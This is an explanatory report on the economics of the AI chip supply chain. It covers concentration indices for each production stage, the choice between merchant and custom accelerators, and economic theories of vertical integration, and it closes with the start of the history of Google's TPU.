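# Large AI buyers that design their own chips, and the structure of the AI hardware supply chain

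## How AI chips are designed, made and bought

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of Nvidia, an American company that sells them worldwide. Google designs a different kind for itself, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies now also design or order their own chips. All of these companies buy or rent accelerators in huge numbers, so they are taking over some of their suppliers' work, above all Nvidia's.

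Economists call it vertical integration when a firm takes over a stage of production that it used to buy from others. The term can mislead for AI chips, because technology companies said to "make their own chips" almost always design them, usually with considerable outside help, and pay other firms to manufacture them. How much this changes depends on what the other stages of production are and how few firms carry out each one.

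### Measuring concentration

Economists measure how few firms supply a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 60% of a market adds far more to the score than six firms with 10% each.

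Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1,410 for these three (841 + 400 + 169). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported the same figure for cloud computing in a study that applies the index to most stages of the AI supply chain. The full index would be slightly higher because this sum leaves out smaller providers; adding Alibaba's 4% and Oracle's 3% would raise it by 25 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about seven. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

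A high score does not prove that a seller can charge what it likes. Akimitsu notes that a large market share may not bring matching pricing power when the buyer is also powerful, and the buyers of AI chips include some of the richest companies in the world. Several scores also rely on analysts' estimates of market share, since the firms do not publish the numbers.

### The stages of the chain

Engineers start by describing a chip's logic in code. Specialised programs then turn that code into a physical layout of billions of transistors and check that it will work. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, dominate the market for these tools. Akimitsu gives the top three 74% of the market and an index of 2,030, the lowest score among the chip-making steps. Nvidia and the companies trying to replace it use the same tools.

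Chip design is the stage that the big buyers have entered. The designer decides what arithmetic the chip will do fastest, how much memory it will carry and how thousands of chips will exchange data, and it writes the software that lets programmers use the chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing capacity, lists Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon as the designers of the leading accelerators. For this stage, Akimitsu gives only the largest supplier's share, about 86% of AI accelerators, and that supplier can only be Nvidia. The square of 86 is 7,396, so the concentration index would be at least that high.

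Nvidia's 86% share does not match Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs alone at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million had been sold in total by the end of 2025. If TPUs make up about a fifth of all the capacity ever sold, Nvidia cannot have 86% of it. Some of the gap may come from comparing one year's market with a stock built up over several years. Most of it probably arises because chips that Google keeps for itself have no market price, so sales tallies tend to omit or undervalue them.

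Once a design is finished, it goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry prints the circuits on round slices of silicon called wafers and cuts each wafer into separate pieces called dies. The leading accelerators use the manufacturing generations known as 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer of either kind costs about $20,000 and yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, and that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced capacity. Akimitsu's figure for the same stage, 92%, covers Taiwan as a whole, so it can't be used to calculate a concentration index by firm. Across all foundry work, including the older generations used in cars and household goods, TSMC took 70.4% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 7.1% and China's SMIC 5.2%, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4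 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The squares of the ten largest shares sum to about 5,070. Further upstream, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so the index for that step is 10,000, the maximum.

An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data as fast as the processor can use it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in volume. Akimitsu's index of 4,174 is based on their shares at the end of 2025, which were 57%, 22% and 21%. Counterpoint Research, the source of those shares, has since reported 50%, 33% and 18% for the second quarter of 2026, which would lower the index to about 3,900. Memory has become the most expensive part of the chip, and all three makers have more orders than they can fill.

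Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one part. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries thousands of short, dense connections between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC does about 90% of this work, and the market concentration index is 8,100. The foundry that makes the die therefore usually packages it too.

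These steps happen in a fixed order, and a shortage at any one of them holds up the rest. Packaging cannot start until the memory has arrived. Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator ships and that packaging begins about eight weeks before. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Phones and PCs also use advanced wafers, so accelerator designers can get more by outbidding phone makers, but for packaging and memory they compete almost entirely with one another.

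Server makers then combine the packaged chips with networking, power and cooling parts to build servers and racks. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell under their own brands, while Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and Inventec build to order for other companies' brands. A rack holds thousands of components from many countries, and the paper describes this segment as much harder to trace than the others. Akimitsu gives no figure for this segment.

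The racks end up in data centres, whose owners use the computing capacity for their own products or rent it out as a cloud service. The largest owners are called hyperscalers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the $168 billion cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to the latest Synergy figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Using the same three-firm method, the index would now be about 1,290.

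Cloud customers are at the end of the chain, and the most important ones for AI chips are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes these developers as owning very little of the hardware they use. Akimitsu's index for this end of the chain, about 1,150, is based on each developer's share of model traffic on one routing service, OpenRouter, on a single day in July 2026. It is a rough proxy, since most use of AI models does not pass through OpenRouter.

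The table puts the stages side by side. The shares and index values are Akimitsu's.

| Stage | Main firms | Leading share | Index (HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei, Cambricon | 86% (one firm) | no figure; at least 7,396 |
| Manufacture, leading edge | TSMC, Samsung | 92% (Taiwan) | no figure |
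| Lithography machines for the foundry | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn, Inventec, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Supermicro | no figure | no figure |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
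| Cloud customers (AI developers) | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |

Buyers are the least concentrated part of the supply chain, and nearly everything they need comes from the most concentrated part. A buyer that designs its own chip avoids one bottleneck, Nvidia, but still depends on TSMC and the memory makers, as Nvidia does.

### Merchant chips and custom chips

A merchant chip is one that its designer sells to any customer. Nvidia pays for the design, orders wafers and packaging from TSMC, buys the memory, and sells the finished accelerator, often through a server maker. It also carries the risk of holding stock. In January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory, from loose components to finished chips, according to Epoch AI. The customer gets a product that works on delivery, with software that most AI programmers already know. The price covers the components,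 a share of the design cost and Nvidia's margin, which is unusually large for a hardware company.

A custom chip is designed for one buyer, which is also its first user. The buyer's own engineers usually decide what the chip should do and write much of its logic. Few buyers have the staff to do the rest, so they hire a design partner such as Broadcom or Marvell. The partner turns the logic into a layout that the foundry can print, and supplies ready-made circuits that are hard to design well, such as the high-speed links that carry data on and off the chip. It then typically books foundry and packaging capacity, tests the chips and delivers them at an agreed price. The division of labour varies, and a more experienced buyer can take over some of the partner's tasks.

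Broadcom has long filled this role for Google's TPU. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025, excluding the cost of the data centres around them. Amazon relies more on Annapurna Labs, a chip-design company it owns, with support from Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip.

Designing a chip and its software has a one-off cost that does not depend on how many chips the foundry makes. Nvidia can spread this cost over customers across the world. The buyer of a custom chip bears it alone, but pays a design partner's mark-up instead of Nvidia's. The distinction between the two kinds of purchase is also less clear than it was, because a company that has designed a good chip for itself can decide to sell it to others, as Google has begun to do.

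In both arrangements, the buyer leaves manufacturing to another company. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that a plant for cutting-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and that running one at an economic yield (the share of dies that work) takes know-how that is very hard to copy. "Vertical integration" therefore nearly always means that a buyer has taken over some or all of the design. Most of these buyers have stopped well short of replacing Nvidia. They practise partial integration, using chips they designed for some of their needs and buying other companies' chips for the rest.

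### Who the big buyers are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, most of it in TPUs. The other four had bought most of their capacity from Nvidia. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls and capacity rented abroad.

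Epoch AI attributes around 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 9% each to Amazon and Google. Nvidia reported that its five largest customers of this kind accounted for slightly over half of that revenue in the quarter to January 2026. So Google and Amazon, which have the largest custom-chip programmes, were still among Nvidia's biggest customers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so it assigns the chips Anthropic rents from Amazon to Amazon. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Much of the remainder ran the hyperscalers' own products, such as ad selection and post recommendations.

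These ownership figures are estimates built from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. The H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, which can differ a lot from their speed on real work. The totals omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft designed for themselves, because both companies had made far fewer than Google and Amazon.

### What would count as a change of structure

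Three things can show whether the buyers' chips have changed the structure of this supply chain or have only moved part of the design work from Nvidia to its customers.

The most direct evidence is how much of the computing capacity added each year comes from Nvidia's chips and how much from Google's, Amazon's and other companies'. Capacity is a better measure than revenue here because revenue, as with the 86% figure, makes custom chips look less important than they are. A TPU that Google keeps is counted at what Google paid Broadcom, while a comparable GPU is counted at Nvidia's selling price.

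Shares of profit can move separately from shares of capacity. If Google meets half its needs with TPUs, Nvidia loses those sales, but part of Google's savings goes to Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers. If their supply is scarce enough, these companies can raise prices until Google saves little. Nvidia could also keep its share of capacity but lose profit if it has to cut prices to stop a large customer from switching.

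The number of independent sellers matters most to buyers that do not design their own chips. A university or a start-up gains little from Amazon's Trainium if Amazon keeps every chip for itself. Renting a Trainium chip through Amazon's cloud is a real alternative to renting an Nvidia GPU, but the customer then depends on Amazon for the data centre as well as the chip. The number of independent sellers grows only when a company such as Google supplies its chips to customers to install in their own data centres.

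## What economics predicts when a large buyer can make its own chips

Large buyers took over their suppliers' work long before computers existed. German steel companies bought coal mines to escape a coal cartel, and newspapers own printing presses. Six of economists' explanations for such moves also apply to companies that design their own accelerators. These explanations lead to different predictions about which companies will do it, how many chips they will make and who will get the savings.

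### Two mark-ups instead of one

In *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950), Joseph Spengler defended mergers between two firms in a supply chain that each have monopoly power, because a merger removes one of the two mark-ups. Economists call the loss from having both mark-ups double marginalisation.

Suppose one company sells chips, and another uses them to sell a computing service that needs one chip per unit. Customers buy Q units at a price P = 100 − Q. A chip costs 20 to make, and the service company has no costs besides chips. If the chip seller charges w per chip, the service company earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The chip seller anticipates this and sets w to maximise its own profit, (w − 20) × (100 − w)/2, which gives w = 60. The service company then buys 20 chips and charges customers 80 per unit. The chip seller earns 800 and the service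 company earns 400, for a joint profit of 1,200.

A single firm that did both jobs would face a chip cost of 20 instead of 60. It would sell 40 units at a price of 60 and earn 1,600. Customers would get twice as much computing at a lower price. The two separate firms earn less in total because each sets its mark-up without counting the sales the other loses as a result.

The firms can also fix this without merging. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, point out that a sufficiently detailed long-term contract can do the same as a merger. In the example, the chip seller could offer a package of 40 chips for 1,800. The service company would sell 40 units for 2,400 and keep 600, and the chip seller would keep 1,000 after paying its costs. Both would do better than before. A company that spends billions of dollars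 a year on chips is well placed to negotiate such a package.

The argument also depends on strong market power in both chips and cloud services. Nvidia has it in chips, but the cloud market is much less concentrated, so the second mark-up may be small. The gain comes entirely from the extra 20 chips. If the foundry can make only 20, the merged firm still sells 20 units at 80, joint profit stays at 1,200, and customers are no better off.

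If this were the main reason for custom chips, their owners would offer more computing at lower prices than companies that buy from Nvidia, and the difference would be largest when foundries and memory makers had spare capacity. The motive is probably weak among the biggest buyers, who can negotiate volume contracts anyway.

### When making costs less than buying

A more obvious reason to design a chip is that it may be cheaper. Suppose a buyer needs as much computing as *N* merchant chips provide. At a merchant price of *p*, they cost *Np*. A custom chip costs *c* to make and does a fraction *q* of the merchant chip's work, so the buyer needs *N/q* of them. It must also pay the design cost *F*. Making is cheaper when *Np* is greater than *F* + *Nc/q*. The break-even volume is therefore

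$$N^* = \frac{F}{p - c/q}$$

The term *c/q* is the cost of enough custom chips to replace one merchant chip. The table uses illustrative values of $500 million for *F*, $68,000 for *p* and $42,000 for *c*.

| Work done relative to a merchant chip (*q*) | Cost of replacing one merchant chip (*c/q*) | Break-even volume (merchant chips replaced) | Custom chips needed at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
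| 1 | $42,000 | about 19,000 | about 19,000 |
| 0.8 | $52,500 | about 32,000 | about 40,000 |
| 0.65 | $64,600 | about 148,000 | about 227,000 |

When *q* is below about 0.62, replacing a merchant chip costs more than buying one, so a custom chip doesn't save money at any volume.

For a very large buyer, performance matters much more than design cost. If the buyer needs the equivalent of 500,000 merchant chips, the $500 million design cost comes to $1,000 for each merchant chip replaced, while a fall in *q* from 1 to 0.8 adds $10,500. At a *q* of 0.8, a drop in the merchant's price from $68,000 to $58,000 would raise the break-even volume from about 32,000 to about 91,000.

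How much work a chip does also depends on the job. A chip designed around one company's own software may match a merchant chip on that software but do badly on a customer's unfamiliar model. That favours partial integration, where the company uses custom chips only for jobs with a high *q*.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that a custom chip comparable to Nvidia's Rubin generation would cost its owner $42,000–50,000, compared with $58,000–78,000 for a merchant chip, a capital saving of 20–35%. The custom figure includes a design cost of several hundred million dollars spread over 100,000 chips. A design cost of $500 million would account for $5,000 per chip, leaving $37,000–45,000 for production, a range that includes the $42,000 in the table. At a *q* of 1 and a volume of 100,000, the formula gives a total cost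 of $47,000 per chip, 31% less than the merchant price.

Much of this saving can disappear in use. A chip's speed at generating text with a language model usually depends on how fast it can read the model from memory. Matsuoka assumes that first-generation custom chips achieve 45–55% of their theoretical memory speed, while merchant chips, with more mature software, achieve 60%. If the theoretical speeds are equal, *q* is between 0.75 and 0.92, and the break-even volume is between about 22,000 and 42,000.

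Matsuoka compares running costs by dividing the total cost of hardware, power and operations by the amount of data the chip reads from memory. A well-executed custom chip costs about $0.072 per petabyte (a million gigabytes). The expected result is $0.082, which Matsuoka considers roughly equal to a merchant chip, and a late chip or one with poor software costs $0.105 or more. The comparison depends heavily on the merchant chip's price. Matsuoka's formula gives about $0.085 for a merchant chip bought at $58,000, the low end of the price range, and about $0.097 for one bought at $68,000, the middle. The expected custom chip therefore only breaks even with the cheapest merchant chips but saves about 15% against a mid-priced one.

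These numbers come from assumed parameters, since the real contract prices are private. They also apply to a newcomer that has to build a data centre for its first chip. Matsuoka judges that such a newcomer has a 25% chance of success and a 41% chance of a loss. An established hyperscaler has better odds because its own products can keep the chips in use from the start, and Matsuoka attributes the success of the hyperscalers' programmes to this advantage.

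The formula leaves out an opportunity cost. In a data centre that is short of power, a slow chip uses electricity that a faster one could put to better use. For this reason, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that even free rival chips would be too expensive, according to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026).

On this argument, the first companies to design chips should be those that need tens of thousands of accelerators for steady work of their own, and they should keep buying merchant chips for everything else. When a programme fails, the cause should usually be a low *q*, because the chip came late or the software was weak. The design cost alone should rarely cause a programme to fail at a company of this size.

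### The threat can be enough

A buyer may be able to save money without making any chips. If it is able to design its own, it will never pay a merchant more than

$$\frac{c}{q} + \frac{F}{N}$$

per chip, because that is what replacing the chip would cost. This is the buyer's outside option. With the values above and a *q* of 0.8, the ceiling is $55,000 for a company that needs 200,000 chips and $77,500 for one that needs 20,000. A seller that asks $68,000 would have to give the larger company a discount of $13,000 per chip, worth $2.6 billion in total, but it could ignore the smaller one. The ceiling drops below the merchant's price at the break-even volume of about 32,000 chips, so a company that could not profitably make its own chips gets no bargaining power from the possibility.

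Katz (1987), in *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination*, analysed a monopoly supplier whose customers differ in their ability to make the input themselves. *Price Discrimination in Input Markets* (2010) describes the buyers in this model as a small local store and a large competing chain that operates in several local markets. Like the buyer of 200,000 chips, the chain can spread the fixed cost of making the input over many more sales than its smaller rival can.

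The effect on the small store depends on whether the supplier can charge buyers different prices. If everyone pays the same price, the small store also gets any discount that stops the chain from making its own input. If prices can differ, the supplier can limit the discount to the chain. Katz found that, under reasonable assumptions, separate prices leave every buyer paying more, including the chain. In other cases some prices rise and others fall. Separate prices can also help by keeping the chain from setting up its own production when the supplier could make the input more cheaply.

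These results depend on the large buyer credibly threatening to make the input itself. O'Brien (2014), in *The welfare effects of third-degree price discrimination in intermediate good markets*, studied buyers with other sources of bargaining power, such as how much each side loses if the talks fail. Without a credible threat to make the input, charging each buyer a separate price lowers what identical buyers pay, and often lowers the average price when the buyers differ. Whether Nvidia's discounts to large customers hurt small ones therefore depends partly on how seriously Nvidia takes the large customers' chip programmes.

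A company can make its threat credible by paying for the design in advance. Once it has spent *F*, the ceiling drops to *c/q*, which is $52,500 in the example at any volume. A buyer of 200,000 chips could spend $500 million on a working design, use it to get $15,500 off each merchant chip, and gain $2.6 billion overall even if it never mass-produced its own chip. A buyer of 20,000 chips would lose money on the same plan because it would save only $310 million.

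So the largest customers should get better terms from Nvidia once their own designs work, even if those designs supply little of their computing. Smaller customers should get no such discount. This is hard to check because contract prices are secret. A programme that installs few chips may still have paid for itself through lower prices from Nvidia.

### Being at a supplier's mercy

Williamson (1971), in *The Vertical Integration of Production*, attributed integration to failures in market transactions. Klein and colleagues detailed one of these failures, which economists call hold-up. When one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, the other party can demand better terms, even after they have signed a contract.

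In Klein and colleagues' example, the owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 in running costs. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just over $3,500, so up to $2,000 a day is at risk. The owner can also exploit the publisher if it can't quickly get another press, by claiming unexpected breakdowns and asking for more money.

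Both sides know the danger and spend money to guard against it. They may invest less in equipment that suits only one partner, keep spare facilities or hold larger stocks. Klein and colleagues expect firms to integrate when these precautions cost more than integration. They note that newspapers generally own their presses because they need one immediately and nearby, while book publishers generally don't because they can plan ahead and use a press anywhere in the country. The alternative is a long-term contract, which can be enforced by a court or by the threat of losing future business.

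Companies that use Nvidia's chips make this kind of investment when their engineers spend years writing software for those chips. Nvidia can then charge more for its next generation, up to roughly the cost of moving the software to another chip. A custom chip reduces the buyer's dependence on Nvidia but creates dependence on a design partner. If the design includes the partner's ready-made circuits, switching to a different partner means redoing much of the layout, so the partner can ask for a higher price when the buyer wants a new version. The partner also takes a risk, because it may have reserved foundry capacity for a chip that only one customer can use.

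Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why firms don't buy all their suppliers if integration solves this problem. Turning an independent supplier into an employee doesn't make the supplier less self-interested. No contract covers every situation, and in their answer, owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run, for example, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

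In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, such as the effort of setting up a well-run operation, and later bargain over how to use the assets. Owning an asset gives a manager a stronger bargaining position and more of the benefit, so the owner invests more at the start and the other manager invests less. Integration therefore always discourages some investment. It is worthwhile when the buyer's investment matters more than the effort the supplier will no longer make.

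This suggests that a large AI buyer should own the design of its processors but not the plants that make the chips. The buyer knows which models it will run and writes the software. TSMC and the memory makers must keep improving difficult manufacturing processes, and they would have less reason to do so if a buyer owned their plants. Some broader evidence also suggests that contracts matter. Using data on firms in more than 100 countries, Alfaro and Antràs found that a firm's choice of which production stages to integrate depends on how easily it can write contracts for the stages before and after them.

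Hold-up should therefore lead buyers to take over chip design but not manufacturing. Once they have enough experience, it should also lead them to bring in a second design partner or take over more of the first partner's tasks. Buyers can be expected to do this even when it saves little money at current prices, because it protects them against higher prices later.

### From in-house tool to product

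Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, expected vertical integration to change over an industry's life. A young industry needs materials and equipment that nobody sells, so its firms make their own. As the industry grows, some of these tasks become large enough to support specialists, who can do them more cheaply because they serve many customers. In a declining industry the specialists disappear, and the surviving firms take the tasks back. Stigler's main example was cotton machinery. At first, each American mill had its own workshop for building and repairing machines. The workshops later became a separate machinery industry, which dropped some of its sidelines as it grew.

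Stigler noticed that the first specialist would be a monopolist, but could not charge firms more than their own average cost of doing the task. The same ceiling limits what Nvidia can charge a company able to make its own chips. The break-even formula also shows why such a company might sell chips to outsiders. If it makes 50,000 chips for itself, a $500 million design costs $10,000 per chip. If it sells another 150,000, the design cost per chip falls to $2,500.

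The evidence in Stigler's article is thin, as he admitted. Among American manufacturing companies with several plants, the share whose plants supplied one another fell from 13.0% in 1919 to 10.0% in 1937. Those integrated companies may still have produced a larger share of output by 1937, because companies with several plants were growing in importance.

Later economists found limits to the argument. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, confirmed Stigler's prediction in a model where new firms can enter freely and compete, a condition that doesn't describe advanced chips very well. de Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, showed that firms can fail to coordinate on splitting up production when doing so would benefit them, and that established firms may exploit the failure. For instance, AI developers might wait to adapt their software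 until a new chip seller had proved reliable, while the seller waited for customers before investing in support.

The AI industry has grown enormously while its largest firms have moved into chip design, which seems to contradict Stigler. But Stigler also argued that when a cartel or monopoly keeps the price of an input far above its cost, buyers try to escape by making it themselves. The Rhenish-Westphalian coal cartel had this problem for decades, as steel, chemical and shipping companies, and even the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt, bought their own mines. Nvidia's high margin gives buyers a similar reason to make their own chips, and the growth of the market gives them a reason to sell those chips to others. The likely result is a company that starts designing chips to avoid Nvidia's price and ends up competing with Nvidia for customers.

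Evidence from other industries suggests that selling to outsiders is normal for a firm that owns an earlier stage of production. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) studied American firms that own both a plant that makes an input and a plant that could use it. Their 2012 working paper, *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, combined the US Economic Census, which identifies the owner of every plant, with a survey of individual shipments in 1993 and 1997. It counted two industries as linked if at least 1% of one industry's sales went to the other, and a shipment as internal if it went to a postal area where the same firm owned a plant in the linked industry.

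The sample had about 67,500 yearly observations of plants that made inputs and covered 6.3 million shipments. Almost half of the plants sent nothing to their own firm. For the median plant, internal shipments made up 0.4% of all shipments by number and less than 0.1% by value. The share for all plants combined was much higher, at 16% of value, because a few large plants worked mostly or entirely for their owners. Only 1.2% of plants sent everything to their own firm.

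Atalay and colleagues checked whether the result held under other measures. Counting any shipment to the same county as internal raised the median internal share to 7.2%, but a quarter of the plants still had no internal shipments. Because some plants produce far more than their owners can use, they also measured internal shipments as a share of the smaller of the plants' output and the firm's own needs. That median was 0.3%. They argue that firms own several stages of production mainly to share things like management, know-how and research. They found that after a firm buys a plant, the plant starts making products the firm already made and shipping to places the firm already served.

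Ownership still affects where goods go. *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (Atalay, Hortacsu and colleagues, 2017) found that when a firm owned an additional plant at a destination, its shipments there rose as much as if the distance were 40% shorter.

The data cover factories in the 1990s, and a company that designs chips but hires TSMC to make them would not be counted as an integrated manufacturer. A chip programme that supplies only its owner most resembles the small group of large, dedicated plants. If the pattern holds for chips, though, such programmes should start selling to outside customers as they mature. Part of their value should also be knowledge that doesn't appear in shipment figures, such as how to build data centres or what a fair price for a merchant chip is.

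### Shutting out rivals

Integration can also harm competitors, because an integrated firm might refuse to sell an input to its rivals or charge them more for it. Economists call this foreclosure. Three papers from around 1990 showed when it could happen.

Michael Salinger's *Vertical Mergers and Market Foreclosure* (1988) models a market with several suppliers and several buyers, where some suppliers each merge with a buyer and stop trading with outsiders. The merged firms avoid one mark-up and produce more, but the remaining suppliers face less competition and can charge independent buyers more, so the price to final customers can rise or fall. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990), by Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop, considers two suppliers and two buyers. If one supplier merges with a buyer and commits to not undercutting the other supplier, that supplier can raise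 its price to the remaining buyer. The merged firm could make money by breaking this commitment, which weakens the argument.

Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, model a monopoly supplier that negotiates privately with each buyer. No buyer will pay the full monopoly price, because the supplier might then sell more to that buyer's competitors. If the supplier owns one of the buyers, it has a reason to hold back supplies from the others. Riordan (2005), reviewing theories of this kind, describes them as identifying circumstances in which integration harms competitors and consumers, so they aren't a general case against it.

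Hyperscalers that design chips fit these models imperfectly. In Salinger's model, independent buyers suffer because existing suppliers leave the open market. The hyperscalers were buyers, so when one of them keeps its chips for itself, other buyers have the same number of sellers as before.

The danger is greater once other companies depend on the chip. Suppose a cloud company sells its chips to a rival AI developer and earns $10,000 on each. If it refuses to sell, the rival goes to Nvidia and pays $13,000 more per chip. Refusing is profitable only if the rival's higher costs send the cloud company customers worth more than $10,000 per chip. When Nvidia is a good substitute, the rival loses little, and the cloud company gives up its chip profits for little gain. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models AI companies that supply a model to other firms while competing with them, and similarly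 finds that the incentive to foreclose is weaker where customers can cheaply switch suppliers and stronger where they have built a product around one supplier's features.

*Cementing Relationships*, by Hortacsu and Syverson, is one of the few detailed studies of foreclosure in practice. It followed American cement and concrete plants over several decades. When local markets became more vertically integrated, prices fell, output rose, and new firms entered at the same rate as before. The study found little sign that foreclosure mattered and suggested that the more productive firms were the ones that integrated. However, cement is a standard product, and concrete makers can change suppliers without rewriting software, which buyers of AI chips may have to do.

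If foreclosure motivates chip owners, they should keep their newest chips for themselves, make direct competitors wait longer than other customers, or refuse to supply those competitors. If they sell their best chips to competing AI developers, the profit on the chips must matter more to them than foreclosure.

### Where the profit goes when capacity is short

All six arguments are mainly about the buyer and the chip designer, but the numerical example of double marginalisation shows how TSMC and the memory makers can capture the saving from a custom chip.

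When the service company bought from the chip seller, it paid 60 per chip and bought 20 chips. The chip seller paid the manufacturers 20 per chip. Suppose the service company now designs its own chip and pays the manufacturers directly. At a price of 20, it would buy 40 chips, but the manufacturers can make only 20. They can raise their price to 60 and still sell all 20, because the service company wants exactly 20 at that price. The service company earns 400, the same as before it had its own chip, and customers still pay 80. The manufacturers earn 800 more, which is what the chip seller used to earn. If the manufacturers could make 30 chips, the price would be 40 and the service company would earn 900. It would keep the whole gain, and earn 1,600, only if the manufacturers could make all 40.

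Profit goes to the stage with too little capacity because buyers there bid against one another, and owning a different stage doesn't help a company in that bidding. A shortage is worth more to suppliers in a concentrated market, and Akimitsu's concentration index is high for both packaging and memory. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of the hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins and substantial barriers to entry, so a shortage won't quickly attract new competitors. Matsuoka concludes that a custom chip removes the merchant's margin, but that memory, close to half of the component cost, still comes from the same three suppliers at the same high prices. A small buyer usually pays more for memory and gets it later.

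Custom chips could even make the shortage worse. At a *q* of 0.8, a buyer needs 1.25 custom chips to replace one merchant chip. If each custom chip needs as much memory and packaging as a merchant chip, the buyer uses 25% more of these scarce inputs to do the same work.

A supplier may charge less than it could, perhaps to keep good relations with its customers. It then has to ration its output, and the profit it gives up goes to whoever gets an allocation. Stigler thought such rationing gave firms the strongest reason to integrate. When price controls kept American steel cheap and scarce during and after the Second World War, steel companies moved into fabricated products to get around the controls. If TSMC keeps its prices moderate, a buyer with a large reservation of packaging capacity can keep much of the saving from its own chip, but a buyer without a reservation gets nothing, even if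 its chip is better.

Shortages also protect Nvidia's margin, which complicates any test of the six arguments. Litowitz and colleagues apply the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the seller of a durable product competes with everything it has already sold. Nvidia's older chips keep working, and buyers know a better generation will soon arrive, so patient buyers can wait for a lower price. Few can wait while computing capacity is scarce, but Litowitz and colleagues expect margins to fall as supply catches up and more used chips come on the market. That could happen without any custom chips, so a lower margin at Nvidia would be convincing evidence of the buyers' influence only if customers with their own chips won larger price cuts than customers without them.

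## Google, from a chip for its own use to a product for sale

### A chip for voice search

Google's engineers discussed putting special AI hardware in the company's data centres as early as 2006, but decided against it because the few programs that could use it ran almost for free on spare capacity. They changed their minds in 2013 because of a projection that, if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run its speech-recognition neural networks. Doing that with conventional processors would have been very expensive. This account comes from *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) by Jouppi, Young and colleagues, the engineers who built the first TPU.

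Google started an urgent project to design a chip for inference (running a finished model), aiming for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. It kept buying GPUs for training (creating a model from data). Design, testing, manufacture and installation took 15 months, and Google began using the first TPUs in 2015.

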